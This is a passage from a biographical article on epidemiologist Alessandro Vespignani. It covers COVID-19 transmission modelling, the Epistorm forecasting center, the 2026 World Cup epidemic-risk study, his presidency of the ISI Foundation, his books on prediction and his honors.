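Even in the scenario with halved transmission, the virus had entered other countries about 100 times by February 1, and any of those arrivals could have started an outbreak. Jessica Davis, another member of the laboratory, led a follow-up study. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) used 200,000 simulations covering 30 European countries and the continental United States. This version of GLEAM included contact patterns by age, actual changes in air traffic and each government's restrictions.

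They dated the start of local transmission to the first day with at least ten new local infections, because an outbreak of that size is very unlikely to die out by chance. California most likely reached this point in the week of January 19, 2020, New York in the week of February 2, and Italy, the United Kingdom, Germany and France near the end of January. Each estimate spans several weeks. Italy's 90% range, for example, runs from the week of January 6 to the week of January 30.

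At the time, most countries were testing only people who had symptoms and a travel link to China. By March 8, surveillance had detected about 9 of every 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 of every 1,000 in Europe.

Travelers from China mattered mainly at the beginning. In the simulations, they accounted for 72% of the infections that reached Italy before its outbreak began. But China's share of all introductions up to the end of April was very small. Over that period, 84% of introductions into Spain came from within Europe, and 78% of those into Texas came from within the United States. When Davis and her co-authors simulated broader testing that did not depend on travel history, the epidemic progressed considerably more slowly.

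The model reproduced reasonably well the order in which states and countries passed 100 infections. Other evidence suggested that Italy was the first of the 30 European countries with sustained transmission, so the group kept only simulations with that result. The model's early date for Italy is therefore not an independent finding.

In the simulations, 58% of introductions into the United Kingdom came from Europe, whereas an analysis of virus genomes had put the share at about 90%. Davis and colleagues said that the difference could come from the design of their model or from uneven sampling of genomes. They also could not fully separate the effect of air travel from that of population size, since places with many residents also have many flights. They presented the results as a statistical picture of how the virus probably spread, not as proof of early infections in any particular place.

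### Epistorm

Vespignani's team was one of several that advised the White House on COVID-19. In September 2023 the CDC awarded Northeastern $17.5 million over five years for Epistorm, an outbreak-forecasting center that he leads. He said in Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern receives $17.5 million from CDC to launch infectious disease prediction center* (2023) that its purpose was to create something like a National Weather Service for epidemics. Rural areas were a priority. A week or two of warning could let a small hospital free up two or three more emergency or intensive-care beds.

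Epistorm has ten member organizations, including two healthcare systems in Maine, Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the institutions where Halloran and Longini worked. Lazer took a leading role, as did Chinazzi, by then a research associate professor in Portland. The center is one of 13 in a national network for which the CDC set aside about $262.5 million, according to HealthITAnalytics' *CDC Awards to Establish National Infectious Disease Forecasting Network*.

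Vespignani has led Epistorm's work since 2024, according to Northeastern University. (The university's article on NetSci credits Epistorm with an instrumental role in responding to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the CDC did not announce the center until more than three years after the pandemic began.)

One project collected data on who has had contact with whom in the United States since the pandemic, broken down by income, race, ethnicity and sex. Epidemic models need such data to estimate who infects whom. Vespignani said work, school, travel and social life had not simply returned to their earlier patterns, and that models using pre-pandemic data would give wrong estimates of the risk of transmission and of when to prepare.

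Vespignani also co-authored a study of aircraft wastewater as an early warning of new outbreaks, which can spread unnoticed, as COVID-19 did. Existing methods mostly test people at borders or in hospitals, so "we are always late", he said in a press excerpt on his Northeastern news page. Wastewater can reveal a pathogen without anyone having to choose which passengers to test. Epistorm is working to include samples from selected airports in its forecasts and to expand the network to also detect diseases emerging in low- and middle-income countries.

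### The 2026 World Cup

Vespignani helped assess the epidemic risk from the 2026 World Cup, twelve years after the 2014 World Cup, which some had suspected of bringing Zika to Brazil. Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, coordinated the research team. In *Why epidemic risk at the 2026 World Cup*, Lessler, Smith and colleagues (2026) assessed how likely visitors were to bring each of 77 pathogens to the United States, whether it could then spread, and how much harm it would do. The added risk was close to zero for 63 of them. The other 14 included mosquito-borne diseases that could spread in some host cities, seasonal respiratory viruses and a few rare but very dangerous infections.

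Epistorm also built a public dashboard that compared, for 12 diseases, the infections expected from ordinary travel with those expected from additional World Cup visitors. The United States was expecting between 750,000 and 1.5 million visitors on top of the roughly 10 million who normally arrive in June and July, according to Northeastern Global News' *Could the World Cup trigger the next pandemic?* (2026).

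Dengue had one of the larger expected increases. About 13 cases a month were already arriving in the United States from eight countries with active outbreaks, and the tournament might add one to five. Miami could expect one or two more than its usual four. The researchers expected no increase in imported measles cases, which usually numbered about one a month. Vespignani advised people not to panic, but not to dismiss the risk either.

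These estimates rely on disease rates in the visitors' home countries, and Lessler and colleagues cautioned that rates among people who travel to a World Cup may differ. The dashboard left out COVID-19 because some cases were almost certain.

The CDC was the main funder of the World Cup study, and Epistorm's five-year award runs until 2028. In June 2026 the team was updating the dashboard as outbreaks developed and hoped to do the same for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. Health officials were also using Vespignani's work to monitor an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The wider network was still active that summer. CDC's *Insight Net* (2024), a web page the agency updated in August 2026, describes how the network's members have helped health departments respond to outbreaks.

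## The ISI Foundation, writing for the public, and honors

Alongside his job in Boston, Vespignani has been president of the ISI Foundation since October 2022. The foundation is a private non-profit research center in Turin, Italy, that applies data science and the study of complex systems to health and social problems.

### Who founded ISI and who pays for it

ISI stands for Istituto per l'Interscambio Scientifico, or Institute for Scientific Interchange. The ISI Foundation says it was founded in 1983 and names Fondazione CRT as its partner and funder. Fondazione CRT is the charitable successor of Turin's savings bank and the third-largest banking foundation in Italy by net assets. Fondazione CRT was created in 1991, so the original backer was presumably the bank itself.

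Regione Piemonte's *Nuovo Statuto della Fondazione "Istituto per l'Interscambio Scientifico"* (2013) names four founders: the Piedmont region, the province of Turin, the city of Turin and Fondazione CRT. A later resolution by the regional council dates the notarial deed that created the foundation to February 1988. The institute had probably been operating for some years before it legally became a foundation.

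ISI also coordinates the Lagrange Project, which Fondazione CRT funds. The project has supported more than 800 young researchers since 2003 at a cost of over €44 million, according to Fondazione CRT's *Lagrange Project*. It offers ten applied research fellowships a year and tries to connect universities with businesses in northwestern Italy.

### From collaborator to president

Vespignani had ties to ISI long before his presidency. Colizza moved there from his Indiana group in 2007, and by 2014 Vespignani was listing the foundation as an affiliation on his papers. The ISI Foundation's website lists more than 70 of his publications, starting with the 2012 comparison of the swine flu forecast with what happened. Several concern Influenzanet, a European system in which volunteers report their own flu symptoms online. One from 2025 describes Influcast, a joint effort by Italian research groups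 to forecast flu-like illness.

The ISI Foundation announced his appointment in *Prof. Alessandro Vespignani has been appointed as the new President* on October 6, 2022. Fondazione CRT's *Scientist Alessandro Vespignani is the new President of Isi Foundation* reports that Fondazione CRT and a related body, Fondazione Sviluppo e Crescita-CRT, chose him unanimously. It describes these two as the founding partners and does not mention the region or the city.

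He said he was taking over from "the extraordinary scientists who preceded me" but didn't name any of them, and the announcement doesn't name his immediate predecessor either. He described his plans only in general terms, saying that the pandemic had taught everyone the value of data and that he looked forward to working with the foundation on the challenges in that field. Massimo Lapucci, then secretary general of Fondazione CRT, wanted faster work on the social effects of data. The two foundations had already set up a center for "data science for social good" in Turin's former railway repair works.

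As well as being president, Vespignani chairs ISI's scientific advisory board. The foundation's website still listed him in both roles in June 2026.

ISI's best-known public activity is the Lagrange Prize for research on complex systems and data. Fondazione CRT established and funds the prize, and ISI coordinates it. The first winners, in 2008, were the mathematician Yakov Sinai and the economist Brian Arthur. The physicist Giorgio Parisi won in 2009, twelve years before his Nobel Prize, and Barabási won in 2011. There were no winners from 2020 to 2022. The 2026 prize went to Dashun Wang of Northwestern University, who studies how scientific discoveries come about, according to Northwestern Innovation Institute's *Northwestern's Dashun Wang Receives 2026 Lagrange Prize*. Wang, Barabási and the 2023 winner, the computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad, have all written papers with Vespignani.

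### A book about prediction

Before he became president, Vespignani wrote *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* ("The Algorithm and the Oracle") with the journalist Rosita Rijtano for Italian readers outside science. Il Saggiatore published it in 2019. Foreign publishers had bought the Chinese and Hungarian rights by August 2020, according to newitalianbooks' *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* (2020).

An English proposal for the book, Vespignani and Copioli's *The Oracle and the Algorithm* (2020), lays out the argument chapter by chapter. The proposal lists Rosita Copioli as co-author, but the published book credits Rijtano. The argument starts from the old ambition to create a physics of society. In the nineteenth century Adolphe Quetelet, impressed by the success of mechanics, tried to describe society through statistics and the idea of an average person. But people seemed too complicated for equations, and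 there was far too little information about how they interacted.

Vespignani thinks both obstacles have shrunk. Complexity science has shown that a group can behave in regular ways without a leader. Ants build an elaborate colony by following simple rules, with none of them directing the work, and fashions and political polarization can arise among people in a similar way. Phones, card payments and web searches now record where people go, what they buy and what they want to know. According to the proposal, 90% of human actions are easy to foresee, but it gives no source for the figure.

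The proposal uses the seasons to explain two ways that algorithms turn such records into forecasts. Anyone who has lived through other Augusts can predict that an August day will be between 20 and 30°C. Machine learning does much the same with far more data, finding patterns too faint or complicated for people to notice. The proposal describes programs of this kind that predict a person's politics, taste in films or chances of divorce, or how far a scientist's career will go. It also promises to use such tools to forecast the book's own sales in various countries.

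Alternatively, one can work out the seasons from the Earth's motion around the Sun. An algorithm of this kind contains equations for how the system changes, and the computer applies them step by step from a known starting point. Weather forecasts and GLEAM both work this way. Such models can include a statistical copy of a neighborhood, whose simulated residents match the real ones in age, job, family size and travel habits. Researchers can then introduce a virus or a flood and see what would probably happen.

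The difference matters most when a virus is new, because a program trained on past flu seasons has little relevant data, while a simulation needs only estimates of how the virus spreads.

### Where forecasts fail

The proposal's main cautionary example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches. In February 2013 it emerged that the system had predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC estimated from surveillance reports. Vespignani, Lazer and two colleagues examined the case in a 2014 *Science* article, which gave the chapter its title. They found that some search terms had matched earlier flu data by coincidence, and that Google's changes to its search engine affected what people typed.

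Vespignani's first attempts to model Zika failed. His team had included mosquitoes, climate and travel, but their simulation predicted that 80% of the population would catch the virus. While writing formulas on his office window, he realized that the model needed data on living conditions, because people in homes with window screens are less likely to catch the virus than people in poor suburbs. Adding these data made the estimates realistic. The error was easy to spot because the result was absurd, but a model that leaves out something important and still gives a plausible figure is more dangerous.

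His 2009 essay had already raised the problem that people react to epidemics. He has since contrasted epidemics with the weather. "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway," he said in a press excerpt on Northeastern University's profile of him. But an alarming epidemic forecast may turn out wrong because the public believed it and stayed at home. In 2025 he and two colleagues published a comparison, based on COVID-19 data, of models that include such behavior.

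The proposal sometimes makes much bolder claims than his research does. It says that "a future without secrets, a future we can control" is almost within reach, and that computers could forecast events including civil wars and gunfights the way they forecast next weekend's weather. His own swine flu forecast was largely right about the timing but far less precise than that.

### Who gets to predict

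A different concern is who controls accurate forecasts. The proposal points out that oracles in ancient Greece had power because people consulted them before important decisions. Its modern examples include Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data from 50 million Facebook accounts to send Americans targeted political messages. In 2016 a laboratory at the Chinese search company Baidu announced a system for predicting where large crowds would form. It could help prevent deadly crushes, but a government could also use it to suppress protests. Algorithms can also be unintentionally unfair, because they pick up prejudices from their programmers or the data.

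In the book's epilogue, Vespignani expects a divide between governments that can forecast and governments that cannot. Those that can would have little reason to admit it. He compares forecasting with nuclear research, which national and international agencies supervised from early on. Private technology companies now have the methods and the data, which he likens to the plutonium. The only check he sees is publicly funded university research, which can show openly what such forecasts can do. But the companies give researchers very little data.

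The comparison is useful but imperfect. Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, while anyone who has data can copy it, so an inspector could not simply count the stock of data.

### A public voice in Italy

Vespignani gave a talk called "Algorithms and Oracles" at Italy's Festival della Mente in 2020. His next book for general readers, *I piani del nemico* ("The Enemy's Plans"), appeared in September 2022, a month before he became president of ISI. According to its subtitle, the book explains how the science of forecasting works in times of crisis. He dedicated it to two people "who wanted to go back to school".

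Turin's daily newspaper, *La Stampa*, also interviewed him in November 2023 about the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence, according to ISI Foundation's *Intervista a La Stampa di Alessandro Vespignani* (2023). In another interview a year later, he discussed the world's vulnerability to future health crises and said that policymakers should make better use of science, according to ISI Foundation's *An interview by Alessandro Vespignani published on La Stampa* (2024).

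### Artificial intelligence as a social system

Vespignani's comments on AI mostly concern what happens once large numbers of people use it. In 2024 Northeastern publicized a proposal for a new field called "Human AI Coevolution", which would study the feedback loops between people and AI systems. People produce the data an AI system learns from, the system influences their choices, and those choices become new data. Vespignani was among the proposers at Northeastern, along with Eliassi-Rad, Barabási and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates.

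He used the same term in October 2025, when the Lagrange Prize went to Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Rahwan studies AI systems in use, somewhat as a biologist studies animals in the wild, because an algorithm built for one purpose can have unexpected effects when millions of people use it. In the ISI Foundation's *The 2025 Premio Lagrange-Fondazione CRT Award Goes to Scientist Iyad Rahwan* (2025), Vespignani said of these systems that "knowing how they are built is not enough" and that researchers also need to study how they interact with people and what effects they have.

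By May 2026 the relationship between people and AI had become one of NetSI's main subjects. In an interview with Northeastern Global News, Vespignani called AI "the most puzzling and at the same time complex system we have ever built." He said that AI systems "have agency in the world" and that nobody can even decide how to regulate them without understanding how they work.

Given his remarks about Rahwan, this seems to mean more than understanding the software. An engineer could know exactly how a chatbot produces its sentences without knowing how it would affect a country's politics if half the population asked it for advice. A chatbot and the people who use it form the kind of system he had been calling techno-social since 2009.

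The book proposal urged readers to work out how to regulate algorithms "before it is too late", but a new field of research takes years to produce results. Neither the proposal nor the 2026 interview covers what governments should do in the meantime.

### Honors

Most of Vespignani's honors come from scientific societies. Fondazione CRT also mentions his membership of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science. The others include:

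- Fellowships of the American Physical Society, the Network Science Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science
- 2011: membership of Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars
- 2016: Aspen Institute Italia Award
- 2017: honorary doctorate from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands
- 2018: John Graunt Award, and an award from the Complex Systems Society
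- 2019: an Italian prize for science writing

The Network Science Society gave Vespignani its Euler Award in September 2020 (Network Science Institute, *Alessandro Vespignani receives the 2020 Euler Award of the NetSci Society*, 2020). The society cited his "discovery of the impact of heterogeneous structured populations on disease dynamics", according to CIDID, the infectious disease modeling center for which his team studied Zika. The phrase covers uneven contacts, as in the 2001 work on the epidemic threshold, and uneven travel, as in the later airline models.

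In December 2020 the Italian government made Vespignani a knight of the Order of the Star of Italy for helping Italy and the United States work together during the pandemic.

In 2025, the European Physical Society's Statistical and Nonlinear Physics Division awarded him a physics prize for "unveiling the universal principles governing epidemic spreading and information diffusion", according to the society's *The EPS SNPD Prizes 2025 are announced!*. Physicists call behavior "universal" when it stays the same in systems whose details differ, such as computer viruses and human infections.

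The other winner was Witten, whose growth model had been the starting point for Vespignani's doctoral thesis more than thirty years earlier. The society cited Witten's work on aggregation and on polymers and other soft materials. Vespignani told Northeastern University that the award was a surprise and that sharing it with "a master of the field" brought him full circle. In the ISI Foundation's *Alessandro Vespignani insignito del Premio EPS* (2025), he called science a team effort and said the prize recognized the work of his whole group.
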